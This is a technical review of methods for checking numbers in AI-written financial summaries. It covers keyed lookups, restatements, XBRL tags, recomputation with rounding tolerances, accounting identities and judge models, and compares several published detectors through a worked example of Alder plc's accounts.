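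The key needs a field for whether a figure is adjusted or reported, because a release like Gap's contains both. A sensible rule is to compare a figure with the adjusted value if the text says "adjusted" or "excluding", and with the reported value otherwise. This rule rejects Bing's "adjusted" gross margin of 37.4%, because Gap's adjusted figure was 38.7%. Companies choose what to exclude and may publish more than one adjusted profit for the same quarter, in which case the key should also include the exclusions.

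Years can be ambiguous too. Gap's fiscal 2022 ended in January 2023, so "2022 revenue" could mean two different twelve-month periods. The program should convert each fiscal year to dates using the company's own calendar and match only identical periods. Comparing different periods also causes false alarms. Hall and colleagues describe a correct answer for fiscal 2025 that their system rejected after comparing it with fiscal 2026 data.

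Restatements are harder because the original and restated figures can have the same company, measure, period and unit. Suppose Alder's previous annual report gave FY2024 revenue as $1,150.0 million, and the company later restated it to the $1,147.0 million in the current table. Growth in FY2025 would be 11.7% from the original figure and 12.0% from the restated one. The program therefore needs the filing date of each value. It should normally use the latest value available when the text was written. If the text matches an older value, the program should flag the figure to the reviewer as out of date rather than invented.

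In the shareholding reports that Zhu and colleagues used, an amendment that restates the holdings replaces the earlier rows, but one that lists new holdings adds to them. A program that always keeps only the latest document would lose genuine holdings.

Test sets tend to avoid restatements. *FinVerBench* (2026), Silu Panda's benchmark for checking financial statements, leaves out companies whose data are inconsistent because of restatements or tagging differences. Zhu and colleagues exclude quarters with restated earnings per share from their questions. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle restated figures.

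### A ledger of facts with supporting quotations

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system that turns filings into a ledger of keyed facts and answers questions from it. Agand developed and tested VeNRA at FactAI Lab, the company that builds it, so all the results below are the developer's own.

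Each row of the ledger has fields for the company, measure, value, unit, scale and period, a supporting quotation and its position in the source, and a note for details such as "restated". The row's identifier depends only on the company, measure and period, so an original and a restated value with the same measure name would get the same identifier, and only the note would distinguish them.

A program without a language model reads the tables. It uses indentation to build full names such as "Assets > Current Assets > Inventory", and it exempts per-share rows from a heading like "in millions". For facts in prose, a language model proposes each row and must supply a word-for-word quotation from the passage. VeNRA then looks for the quotation in three ways, moving to the next only if the previous one fails:

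1. Exact: the whole quotation appears in the passage, apart from differences in spacing.
2. Partial: the longest number in the quotation, such as "615" in "$615 million", appears in the passage.
3. Fuzzy: some stretch of the passage contains more than 55% of the quotation's words, and a closer comparison of characters confirms the match.

If all three fail, the system cannot use the fact in calculations.

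A second test is meant to catch real numbers with invented labels. It measures how many words of the measure's name occur in the passage. If *M* is the set of words in the name and *T* the set of words in the passage, the score is

*s* = |*M* ∩ *T*| / |*M*|,

and VeNRA rejects the fact if *s* is below 0.30. Common words such as "net" and "total" do not count.

A row can pass these tests and still be wrong. Suppose the passage reads "Operating income was $141.3 million in FY2025, compared with $114.7 million in FY2024." The model proposes an FY2025 operating income of $114.7 billion and invents the quotation "operating income of $114.7 billion in FY2025". The exact search fails, but the partial search finds "114.7", and the name scores 1.0 because both words of "operating income" occur in the passage. The row passes with the wrong scale and the wrong year. Requiring an exact quotation would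 not prevent the error in the year, because the model could quote "compared with $114.7 million" and attach it to FY2025.

The threshold of 0.30 is also low. One shared word is enough for any name of up to three words, since 1/3 is above 0.30. In the passage about operating income, "operating expenses" would pass with a score of 0.5, and "net income" would score 1.0 because only "income" counts. But a correct synonym can fail, since "turnover" scores zero in a passage that uses only "revenue".

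Partial matches were common. Agand's ledger had 3,065 rows, including 1,278 from tables. Of all the rows, 74.5% were exact matches, 24.5% partial and 1.1% fuzzy. If all the table rows counted as exact, partial matches made up 42% of the rows from prose. VeNRA rejected 754 of the 2,541 facts that the language model proposed from prose, but the paper does not measure how many rejected facts were correct or how many accepted ones were wrong.

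In its results, the paper describes the second test differently, as a rereading of the passage that confirms the value, company and period. This could catch the errors above, but the paper does not explain how the rereading works. Anyone copying the design should compare scale and period explicitly, and treat a partial match as a reason for review rather than proof.

In tests on three sets of financial questions, VeNRA answered 49.1% exactly right, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary system that searches the documents and has a language model answer. Agand reports that the hallucination rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that contain a number without support in the source, fell from 4.1% to 1.2%. A real number from the wrong year would not count as a hallucination under this definition, although keys are meant to catch such errors.

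### An auditor trained on damaged records

VeNRA also has a small auditing model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The auditor reads the question, the source passages, the calculation and the answer, then labels the answer as supported, unfounded, or general knowledge that needs no source.

To train the auditor, Agand took correct answers from existing question sets and had a program damage them in four ways. A second model checked the damaged answers, because a swapped number can be right by accident. The table gives an equivalent error for Alder and the results on a small test of 46 pairs, each a correct answer and a damaged copy. The auditor had to label both correctly.

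| What the program changes | Equivalent error for Alder | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| An input to a calculation | FY2025 gross margin of 33.0%, from FY2024 gross profit | 92.3% |
| A table value, replaced by a neighbouring cell | FY2025 operating income of $114.7 million | 92.3% |
| The year in the question, or the source passages | FY2025 figure given for FY2024 | 100.0% |
| The scale or a name | Net income of $96.4 billion | 75.0% |

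The last row is based on only about eight pairs. Agand describes this type of damage as a change of scale or company in one place, and as replacing "operating income" with "operating profit" in another. Many companies use those two terms for the same measure, so a model trained to flag the substitution may reject correct text.

Agand trained the auditor to write its label first and then an explanation. In ordinary training, a one-token label has very little influence when about 150 tokens of explanation follow it, and the model learned to write fluent explanations while labelling most answers as supported. Agand therefore gave errors in the two main labels 50 times the normal weight. In use, the auditor can stop after the label, which took a median of 143 milliseconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 4.1 seconds when it reasoned before the label.

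On the full test set, the auditor labelled both answers correctly in 93.0% of pairs, compared with 5.3% for the same model before training. It caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors, but flagged 18.5% of correct answers from undamaged records. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 17 of them along with 181 correct ones, for a precision of about 8%.

The auditor had to accept the correct answer to get a pair right, so its false-alarm rate on the paired answers was at most 7%. The higher rate on other correct answers suggests that the auditor learned some features of the paired records. Answers in ordinary use are probably more like the other answers than the paired ones.

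Agand also compared the auditor with larger models on the 46 pairs. The auditor got 91.3% right, while the best of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 80.4%. This does not show that a small auditor can beat the best current models, because the test used the same kinds of damage as the training, the other models were older, and three of the six had to answer with a single token.

### Ready-made keys in tagged filings

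In a filing tagged with XBRL, each number comes with the company, a tag for the measure, a date or period, and a unit, so the program does not have to infer them from table headings. The tags describe only the source, so the program still has to assign the right measure to the figure in the summary, and the standard lists contain many near-duplicate tags. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems trained to choose tags struggle to tell similar ones apart.

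Checks based on tags can be very accurate. Hall and colleagues removed subtotals from statements in the filings of 28 US companies, then wrote 600 questions asking for them. Their system checked answers from six models and accepted none that the researchers could establish were wrong. Among the answers it decided, it rejected 6% of the correct ones from GPT-5.5 and 17% of those from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model. Guan and colleagues tested their own system on the same questions, using answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers, accepted one and left one undecided. It also rejected 17 correct answers.

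The test suits the method because Hall and colleagues took the questions from relationships that the companies had already tagged. Many figures in financial writing have no such tag. When the standard list has no suitable entry, a company may create its own tag, which a program that knows only the standard tags won't recognise. XBRL US (2020) reports that the share of custom tags in 2019 was 17% for companies using American accounting rules. For companies using international rules, it was 19% in the financial statements and 42% with the notes included.

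Some custom tags are unnecessary. The SEC's *Tagging Allowance for Credit Loss Write-Offs and Credit Quality Indicator* describes companies that created their own tags for loan write-offs even though a standard tag existed. In 2010, SEC staff also found too many custom tags, particularly in the notes.

One workaround is to replace a custom tag with its parent in the company's own list of tags, as *treatment of custom tags* does to build broader financial totals. This works for totals but is risky for matching a single figure, because the parent may be a broader measure with a different value.

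The SEC's Company Facts service supplies tagged values for each company. As Zhu and colleagues explain, it includes only standard tags and only facts about the whole company, so a segment's revenue may be tagged in the filing but missing from the download. The benchmark *FinVerBench*, which uses the same service, kept only 43 of its original 50 companies. The other seven used non-standard lists of tags or lacked important lines, and most of those with non-standard lists were financial holding companies. When a tag is missing, the program should therefore search the text of the filing and leave the figure undecided until that search is complete.

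Adjusted profits, forecasts and store counts usually appear only in the text of earnings releases or management's commentary, outside the tagged financial statements. The tables of executives' deferred pay that Zhu and colleagues used have no tags either. They needed 216 rules to work out the correct answers for all their types of filing. Of these rules, 194 were their own choices, and another reasonable choice could have given a different value.

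Guan and colleagues' results show how much harder the task is without tags. On FinQA, a set of questions about passages and tables from financial reports, 83.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were correct before any check. Of the answers their system accepted, 89.0% were correct. On TAT-QA, a similar set, the share of correct answers rose only from 90.9% to 92.1%.

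## Recomputing figures that the source does not state

The growth rate and gross margin in Alder's summary are still unverified because the income statement lists neither. A program can check both by recalculating them. It has to recognise that a figure is derived, choose the formula, fetch the inputs from the source, calculate the result and compare it with the text.

The two revenues give growth of 12.0%, so the summary's figure passes. Gross margin is 501.0 / 1,284.6, or 39.0%, so the summary's 41.2% fails. The check now catches all four wrong figures and accepts both correct ones. Alder is an easy case, though, because both formulas are standard and one small table contains every input.

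Wrong results are often plausible enough that a human reader could miss them. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B calculated a rise of 6.83% where the correct answer was a fall of 9.44%, and a gross margin of 23.93% where the correct answer was 42.63%. It got none of the gross margins or year-on-year changes right. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, solved 72% of the problems, but it dropped the minus sign in every change it got wrong. Zhu and colleagues' tests showed that large current models rarely make arithmetic errors, but these models can still put the wrong inputs into the right formula.

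### Choosing the formula and its inputs

Most derived figures are easy to recognise from their unit or from a word such as "margin", "growth", "average" or "per share", but some look like ordinary amounts. For example, "Revenue rose by $137.6 million" is correct for Alder, but 137.6 is not in the table. The program should therefore look up every figure first and calculate only when the lookup finds nothing. The lookup is also safer when the source gives a ratio, as Gap's release does for gross margin, because companies sometimes define ratios in their own way.

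Hall and colleagues' system looks for the formula in four places, in order: an operation stated in the question, the sums that the company declared in its tagged filing, a registry of 59 financial measures, and a definition in the text of the filing. If none gives a complete formula, the system leaves the answer undecided. Outside their own test set, it left undecided 20 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers on FinanceBench and 80 of GPT-5.5's 403 answers on TAT-DQA, two collections of questions about company reports. In several cases the source contained the values, but the system could not connect them to the concepts in the question. Nineteen of the registry's entries were specific to FinanceBench, so the system might leave even more answers undecided on a new set of questions.

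The program must choose the formula without looking at the generated figure. Alder's wrong margin of 41.2%, for example, equals gross profit divided by the average revenue of the two years (501.0 / 1,215.8). Analysts do use two-year averages in some ratios, such as return on assets, so a program that searched for any plausible formula to fit the figure would accept the wrong margin. Such matches are common because the ten values in Alder's table give 45 ratios below 100%, and there are only about 1,000 percentages with one decimal place in that range. Adding sums, differences and averages makes a chance match much more likely. Like a search by value, a search for a matching formula is useful only after a figure has failed the check.

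A language model can also propose the formula. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to list relationships between numbers in a financial text, in forms such as "(value1 - value2) / value3 = value4", using only values from the text. A program can do the arithmetic and check that the values appear in the text, but it can't confirm that the relationship is the right one.

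Recomputing a figure raises fewer false alarms when two independently written formulas agree. *FormaFin* (2026) deals with covenants, the financial limits that lenders write into loan agreements, where each contract may define its own ratios. A 7-billion-parameter model turned the clauses into formulas, which were then used to check other models' answers. The formulas caught 98.0% to 99.7% of errors by open models and 95.6% of errors by a leading proprietary model, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Two such models wrote provably equivalent formulas for 89% of the questions. On those questions, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8%, and the formulas still caught at least 94.4% of the errors.

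The inputs to the calculation must come from the source, never from the text under review. Suppose Alder's summary added that the operating margin was 8.9%. That matches the operating income of $114.7 million stated in the summary, since dividing it by revenue of $1,284.6 million gives 8.9%, but the true margin is 11.0%.

Both inputs to a growth rate should also come from the same filing, because companies regroup their accounts from year to year. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from Apple's cash flow statement. Apple reported "Other" financing flows for 2020 as −$126 million in its fiscal 2021 filing and as $754 million a year later, because it had merged $880 million of proceeds from issuing stock into that line. A change calculated from one figure under each grouping would be meaningless.

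Evidence from a competition suggests that fetching the inputs is harder than the arithmetic. In one task of the FinReason Cup 2026, systems had to find a value in a tagged filing and then give the value implied by the filing's own accounting relationships. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes an entry that got 95.29% of the 680 test cases right using fixed rules and no language model. The best entries got 97.79%. The organisers recorded a "calculation error" whenever a system found the reported value but gave the wrong calculated one. For one of the three accounting rules behind the cases, the calculated value was the reported value with its sign reversed, at least in all 110 published practice cases. Beskorovainyi worked out that at least 11 of the 12 calculation errors by one joint winner, and 12 of the 13 by the other, fell under this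 rule. The rule requires no addition, so those systems had probably chosen the wrong fact or applied the wrong rule.

### Deriving the tolerance from rounding

Rounded inputs give a range of possible results. If the true values lie within *a* of a printed *x* and within *b* of a printed *y*, and all of them are positive, the true ratio lies between

(*x* − *a*) / (*y* + *b*) and (*x* + *a*) / (*y* − *b*).

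Alder's table rounds to one decimal place, so *a* and *b* are both 0.05. Growth is the ratio of the two revenues minus one, so it is between 1,284.55 / 1,147.05 − 1 = 11.99% and 1,284.65 / 1,146.95 − 1 = 12.01%. That whole range lies within the 11.95% to 12.05% interval for a written "12.0%", so the source confirms the figure.

Now suppose the source gave only "$1.28 billion" and "$1.15 billion". Each could be off by up to $5 million, so growth could be anywhere from 10.4% to 12.2%. Dividing the printed values gives 11.3%, and a program that ignored rounding would reject the correct 12.0%.

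A sensible rule has three outcomes. The figure passes if the calculated range lies entirely within the interval of the written figure, and it fails if the two do not overlap. Otherwise it is undecided, because the source is too coarse. With the revenues in billions, both "12.0%" and "11.3%" are undecided. An editor may accept 11.3% because it follows from the printed values, but its last digit means little when the range is almost two percentage points wide.

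Rounding errors matter more when figures are subtracted. If a source gives the operating margin as 11% this year and 10% last year, both rounded to the nearest whole percent, the actual rise could be anything from zero to two percentage points.

Many systems use a fixed tolerance instead. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) accept a recomputed value within ±0.5% but do not specify whether this means 0.5% of the value or half a percentage point. The difference between the two rules is large. For the exact result in each column heading, the table shows which percentages with one decimal place would pass under each rule.

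| Tolerance | Alder's growth, 12.00% | Alder's gross margin, 39.00% | Growth of 2.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit in the last written digit | 12.0% | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% of the value | 12.0% | 38.9% to 39.1% | none |
| 0.5 percentage points | 11.5% to 12.4% | 38.6% to 39.5% | 1.6% to 2.5% |

A relative tolerance of 0.5% can reject correct figures below 10%, because rounding to one decimal place can move a figure by 0.05 points, which is more than 0.5% of any smaller value. It is too lenient for large percentages. An absolute tolerance of half a percentage point accepts ten different answers in every column, which is reasonable for a margin of 39% but not for growth of 2%. *FormaFin* uses both kinds of tolerance, allowing 0.5 points for one type of answer and 0.5% of the company's current debt for another.

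Hall and colleagues set the tolerance at half a unit in the last place the filing reports, such as $0.5 million for a figure in whole millions. This tolerance allows for rounding in the answer but not in the inputs, an omission that matters most for sums.

### Sums that the accounts must satisfy

Accounting identities are equations that hold in any correct set of accounts. Revenue less cost of sales equals gross profit, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash in the cash flow statement normally equals the cash on the balance sheet. Subtraction has already revealed that Alder's revenue was misread from a scan. A program can use the same equations to check related figures in a summary against each other, even before it consults the source.

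Correct figures do not always add up after rounding. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) gives the example of a company with debtors of €12,141,123 and cash of €45,441,321, which add up to €57,582,444. In millions, these become 12.1, 45.4 and 57.6, but 12.1 and 45.4 add up to 57.5. A check with a tolerance of half a unit in the last decimal place, or €0.05 million, would reject the correct total.

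Under the standard that followed these requirements (XBRL International, 2022), a program adds intervals instead of printed values. A filer's list of tags shows which lines contribute to each total and the weight of each, usually +1 or −1. The program multiplies each line's interval by its weight, adds the results and tests whether the sum overlaps the interval of the stated total. Debtors and cash together lie between 57.40 and 57.60, and the total lies between 57.55 and 57.65, so the figures are consistent. If a filing gives the same fact twice, the program uses the range that both versions allow. A value printed as 5,000 to the nearest thousand and 5,500 to the nearest hundred must lie between 5,450 and 5,500.

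This method can miss small errors, and the size of the errors it can miss grows with the number of lines. For a total of *n* lines, all rounded to the same unit, it accepts a discrepancy of up to (*n* + 1)/2 units. For Alder, it would accept a gross profit of 501.1 but not 501.2. For ten lines in whole millions, it would accept a total that is off by $5 million.

These rules cover only weighted sums within one period, so they can't check growth rates or ratios such as margins. XBRL International also warns that they can raise false alarms when a filing has enough facts to start a calculation but not enough to complete it, and can miss errors when the list of relationships is incomplete. XBRL US's version of the check, in *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021), covers the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement but not the statement of changes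 in equity.

Martin measured how often declared totals add up in 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen US companies. The SEC's filing system accepts reports even when their totals don't add up. Of 104,408 totals, 87.7% matched the sum of their parts exactly. The share rose only to 89.8% after allowing for rounding and for lines that companies had broken down further. Most of the remaining mismatches involved a part with no number for the total's period, and when every part had a number, 98.7% of the totals added up. A program that treated every mismatch as an error would flag about one total in eight, so it should first check that every part has a number.

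In *FinVerBench*, Panda altered one figure at a time in the accounts of 43 companies, by 0.5% to 20%, and tested whether a program with 15 accounting rules could catch the errors. Panda reports that the program caught 52.8% of them. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31.0% of errors in sums within a statement and 14.2% of errors in comparisons with the previous year. The program flagged none of the unaltered accounts, which is unsurprising because Panda had excluded companies with inconsistent data and filled some gaps with values that made the equations hold.

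With a tolerance of 0.01%, the size of the error made almost no difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered line. Widening the tolerance to 1% cut recall to 38.6%, and 5% cut it to 21.5%. When Panda doubled the number of rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set of accounts. One new rule equated capital expenditure with all the cash spent on investing. It ignored acquisitions and sales of investments, and it could be off by more than 1,000% in correct accounts.

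Some wrong figures still satisfy the equations. If a summary overstates both Alder's revenue and its cost of sales by $10 million, the errors cancel and gross profit still comes to $501.0 million. If it copies revenue, cost of sales and gross profit from the FY2024 column and labels them FY2025, the three figures still add up. Swapping two lines within the same total also leaves the sum unchanged. Companies make similar mistakes themselves, and Martin found that Palantir had once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines. An identity can show that at least one figure is wrong, but confirming each figure still requires a lookup under the full key.

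### FinGround's six types of claim

Guo and colleagues' system, FinGround, combines lookup and recalculation. It retrieves passages and tables from company filings, splits an answer into single claims, and sorts each claim into one of six types, which determines how the claim is checked. Alder's gross margin would count as a computational claim, and its growth rate as a comparative one.

For a computational claim, FinGround identifies the formula from a library of 47 templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recomputes the figure with the ±0.5% tolerance. An 8-billion-parameter model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Guo and colleagues trained this model on 3,200 examples labelled by GPT-4o, and count both contradicted and unverifiable claims as hallucinations.

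The FinGround detector was tested on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo to questions about filings. The answers contained 4,847 claims. The table compares FinGround's F1 with that of SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among several answers by the same model.

| Claim type | Main check | Share of claims | F1, FinGround | F1, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numerical | Match with a table cell | 31.2% | 88.1% | 68.2% |
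| Temporal | Compare periods | 18.7% | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| Entity and attribute | Match names with roles | 14.3% | 95.6% | 79.5% |
| Comparative | Recalculate the comparison | 16.8% | 89.7% | 70.8% |
| Regulatory | Look up the regulation | 5.2% | 91.8% | 71.6% |
| Computational | Rebuild the formula | 13.8% | 90.2% | 71.3% |
| All claims | | | 91.4% | 72.8% |

FinGround's F1 of 91.4%, from a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%, is a good result on this test set. Computational claims had the highest hallucination rate, 28.4%, so the rate for all claims must be lower, and a rule that flagged every claim would have an F1 of at most 44%. GPT-4o had a higher F1, 95.0%, but took 18 times as long per claim.

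SelfCheckGPT was the weakest of the other systems. HHEM, a ready-made hallucination classifier, scored 76.3%, and FActScore, which splits text into claims but checks them all in the same way, scored 76.7%. CRAG and Self-RAG, which assess the passages they retrieve, scored 77.6% and 79.1%. FinGround led Self-RAG, the best of these systems, by about 12 points, compared with 19 for its lead over SelfCheckGPT.

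The results also give little support to Guo and colleagues' view that computational claims gained most over SelfCheckGPT because FinGround rebuilds formulas. Those claims gained 18.9 points, but the table shows larger gains for numerical claims (19.9 points) and regulatory claims (20.2), which need no formula. The paper's experiment with the six claim types removed is a better test. The share of unsupported claims in FinGround's final answers to FinQA questions doubled from 3.6% to 7.2%, so sorting claims by type seems to help.

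In another experiment, on 200 computational claims, FinGround caught every error, with an F1 of 98.5%, while FActScore caught 57%. The paper's statement that existing detectors miss 43% of computational errors comes from this FActScore result. FinGround's F1 was lower, at 90.2%, on computational claims in the full test set. The 200 claims may have been easier than the rest, which would explain the difference. FActScore's results also suggest this, since its F1 was 67.1% on the 200 claims and 58.4% on all the computational ones. The paper does not explain how Guo and colleagues selected the 200. FinGround's perfect recall on them is not a reliable estimate of its recall on new text.

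The other systems also had less financial training than FinGround, which had 3,200 examples. When Guo and colleagues adapted HHEM with 500 financial examples and SelfCheckGPT with 1,000, the two systems' F1 scores rose to 81.7% and 79.4%. They estimate that with equal data, FinGround's lead over these two would shrink to between 5.2 and 7.6 points. They did not run that experiment, and the estimate assumes that each doubling of the data brings half the gain of the previous one.

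The paper is also unclear about whose labels the main score uses. It first says that three financial experts labelled the test set. Later it reports an F1 of 90.8% against human labels on 200 examples, compared with 91.4% "against GPT-4o", the model that trained the detector and wrote some of the answers. The small difference suggests that the choice of labels did not inflate the score much.

A bigger limitation is that the answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024, which made many more arithmetic errors than current ones. FinGround's F1 fell to about 88% on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not in the training data. The drop was smallest for computational claims, at 1.8 points, as expected from a check that repeats the arithmetic. No such result exists for the models of late 2026, whose errors more often involve a real number with the wrong meaning.

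FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects, and the paper's main result is for the rewritten answers. On FinQA, 11.3% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were unsupported when it used FinGround's retrieval, compared with 3.6% for the full system, a 68% reduction. But the full system did not answer more questions correctly. It got 75.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 75.8%.

### Small errors and a trial with analysts

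Wrong figures are hardest to catch when they are close to the true ones. Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 50 claims with wrong values within 5% of the truth, and recall fell to 71.4%. That is not a whole number of claims out of 50, so the figure may be an average or have a different denominator. They give a margin of ±6.3 points, but for 50 claims that is only about one standard error. With a sample this small, a 95% interval would run from roughly 59% to 84%.

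Most of the misses were percentages within 0.3 points of the truth or amounts within 2% of it. A tolerance of ±0.5% would explain the missed percentages if it means half a percentage point. Whether it means that or 0.5% of the value, it does not explain a missed amount that is 2% out, which any direct comparison with the right table cell would reject. Guo and colleagues blame the model that matches claims with evidence, which has trouble with values close to the truth. A safer design would rely on the numerical comparison whenever the program has found the right inputs, and on a model's verdict only when it has not.

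Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of 1,000 figures with 20 errors, the change would catch only about four more errors, even if all 20 were near misses, and would add 81 false alarms. FinGround's confidence score, which still needs calibration, had an AUROC of 0.78 on these cases.

Sometimes the source's figures are too rounded to show whether a small difference is an error. In an example from Guo and colleagues, FinGround rewrote a claim to say that an operating margin had improved by 1.2 percentage points. They count this as a new error because the right answer was 1.1. The evidence they quote is operating income of $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion, against $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion the year before. Those printed values do give 1.1, but allowing for their rounding, the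 improvement could be anything from 0.9 to 1.4 points, so only more precise figures could show that 1.2 was wrong.

Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot with 24 analysts at a financial firm, who used FinGround for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. They report a false-alarm rate of 6.1%, based on the analysts' corrections, and a miss rate of 3.8%, based on 27 misses the analysts reported. But 27 out of 1,847 queries is 1.5%. A rate of 3.8% implies a denominator of about 710, which the paper does not identify. It could be the number of wrong claims, which would be the right denominator for a miss rate, or the number of answers the analysts checked closely.

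The 27 reported errors are probably an undercount, because the analysts could report only the errors they noticed. On the test set, where every claim had a label, FinGround missed 9.8% of the wrong claims. The pilot had no control group and no independent review of the answers, and Guo and colleagues describe its results as qualitative signals.

About 15 of the 27 misses involved computational claims whose inputs were missing from the passages that FinGround had retrieved. The reported miss rate was 5.2% on the fifteen filings with scanning errors, unusual formatting or both, compared with 3.1% on the others. In the paper's analysis of false alarms, 52% came from hedged language and 31% from restated figures.

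Twenty of the 24 analysts rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. They strongly preferred references to a table cell over references to a paragraph, because a cell reference let them verify a figure in seconds. They most valued explanations that showed both numbers, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B". The equivalent for a recomputed figure is to show the formula and its inputs. A reviewer of Alder's summary who reads "501.0 / 1,284.6 = 39.0%, but the text has 41.2%" can see at once whether the program used the right lines and year.

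## Asking a second model whether the source supports a figure

Lookup and recalculation caught all four errors in Alder's summary, but they work only when a program can find the right line or formula. That rules out many statements, such as a forecast in a chief executive's letter, which has no row or column to look up, or "profit grew well ahead of sales", which has no standard formula. A second model, given the claim and the source, can check whether the source supports such statements. Several kinds of model can do this, but the results from some of them barely change when the digits do.

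### Five kinds of checker

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To check a figure, the user supplies a passage from the source as the premise and the claim containing the figure as the hypothesis, then flags the claim if the entailment score is too low or the contradiction score is too high.

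A consistency classifier reads the same texts, often with the user's question, but its developers train it directly on supported and hallucinated answers. HHEM, the classifier that Guo and colleagues compared with FinGround, returns a score from 0 to 1. Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter language model adapted for the task, returns "pass" or "fail".

With only one score for all of Alder's summary, an editor would not know which of its six figures to correct. A span detector such as LettuceDetect instead marks the suspect words and gives each marked span a confidence score. Some also propose corrections. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) describes an early example, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads five retrieved Wikipedia documents, marks phrases for deletion and suggests replacements.

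Embedding models do not give verdicts. They turn a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. A detector can compare the claim's vector with the vector of every line in the source, keep the highest similarity and flag the claim if even that is low.

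A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the source, the claim and written instructions. It needs no special training, and it can return whatever the instructions specify, such as a verdict, a quotation or a list of inputs. But it is slow. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took 6.1 seconds per claim.

### Why similar sentences hide a wrong number

The sentences "Alder's operating income was $114.7 million in FY2025" and "Alder's operating income was $141.3 million in FY2025" differ only in the amount, so an embedding model is likely to give them almost the same vector. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that the models generally captured numerical details poorly, such as the difference between market share growing by 2% and by 20%.

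Alder's table makes the problem worse because both amounts are in the same row. A detector that finds the line most similar to the claim will probably select the operating income row whichever amount the claim contains, and similarity cannot show which column the amount came from.

Entailment models have a similar weakness. *EQUATE* (2019) describes a test of GPT, an early OpenAI model, on pairs of news sentences in which the first implied the second. The model's accuracy fell from 72.04% to 51.18% when a quantity in the second sentence was changed to contradict the first. In 42.7% of its errors, the model answered "neutral" instead of "contradiction". A detector would catch those cases only if it flagged neutral answers as well as contradictions.

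That model is far out of date, but Guo and colleagues also found that general entailment models fail on ratios and margins in financial text, even when given the correct passage. For example, a model has to divide 501.0 by 1,284.6 to reject Alder's gross margin of 41.2%, because the wording of the claim doesn't reveal the error.

Large judge models detect changed digits much more often. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered the numbers in true claims from fact-checking websites and gave each claim to several models with the evidence for the original. The table shows how often four of the models rejected the altered claims and how often they wrongly rejected the unaltered ones.

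| Model | Random digits | Wrong number written in words | Minus sign added | Unchanged true claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 86% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 57% | 25% | 15% |

The minus-sign test used only 51 claims, all with percentages. Some of the misses may be reasonable readings, because a phrase like "a fall of -4%" could be bad style rather than an error. The models also rejected between 15% and 24% of true claims, which is harder to excuse. Some rejected correct approximations even more often. When Aarnes and Setty replaced a number such as 25% with a correct range, "between 20 and 30 percent", Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 56% of the claims.

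Adding examples to the prompt changed how often the models rejected claims. With one true and one false claim in the prompt, both explained, Llama 3.3-70B caught 78% of the random replacements, down from 91% without examples. Examples with altered numbers made the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering reject more claims. It caught 88% of the added minus signs, up from 59%, but also rejected 37% of unchanged true claims, up from 28%. Anyone who edits a judge's prompt should therefore remeasure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

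### A prompt that returns checkable evidence

A usable prompt gives the judge one claim at a time, written as a full sentence that includes the company and year: "Alder plc's operating income for FY2025 was $114.7 million." The prompt then asks for four things in this order:

1. Copy the source cell or sentence that gives this quantity, including its row and column headings.
2. State the company, measure, period and unit of the copied evidence.
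3. List any difference between the evidence and the claim.
4. Give a verdict: supported, contradicted or not found.

The verdict comes last so that it can depend on the cell the model has already copied. If the verdict comes first, the quotation that follows may serve only to justify a guess.

Mistakes that Zhu and colleagues found show why the prompt should ask about each detail separately, such as the period and the unit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 as 7,832, but that figure came from a first-quarter report and the correct one was 9,227. Claude Opus 5.5 read a JPMorgan pay table in dollars as if it were in thousands, and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". In both cases the digits match the source, so a judge asked only whether the number appears there could approve the wrong answer.

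The layout of the source matters too. In a plain copy of Alder's table, the year may be several lines above the amount. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by writing each cell's number together with its row label and column header. Given Alder's table in that form, the judge should return the following.

| Field | What the judge should return |
|---|---|
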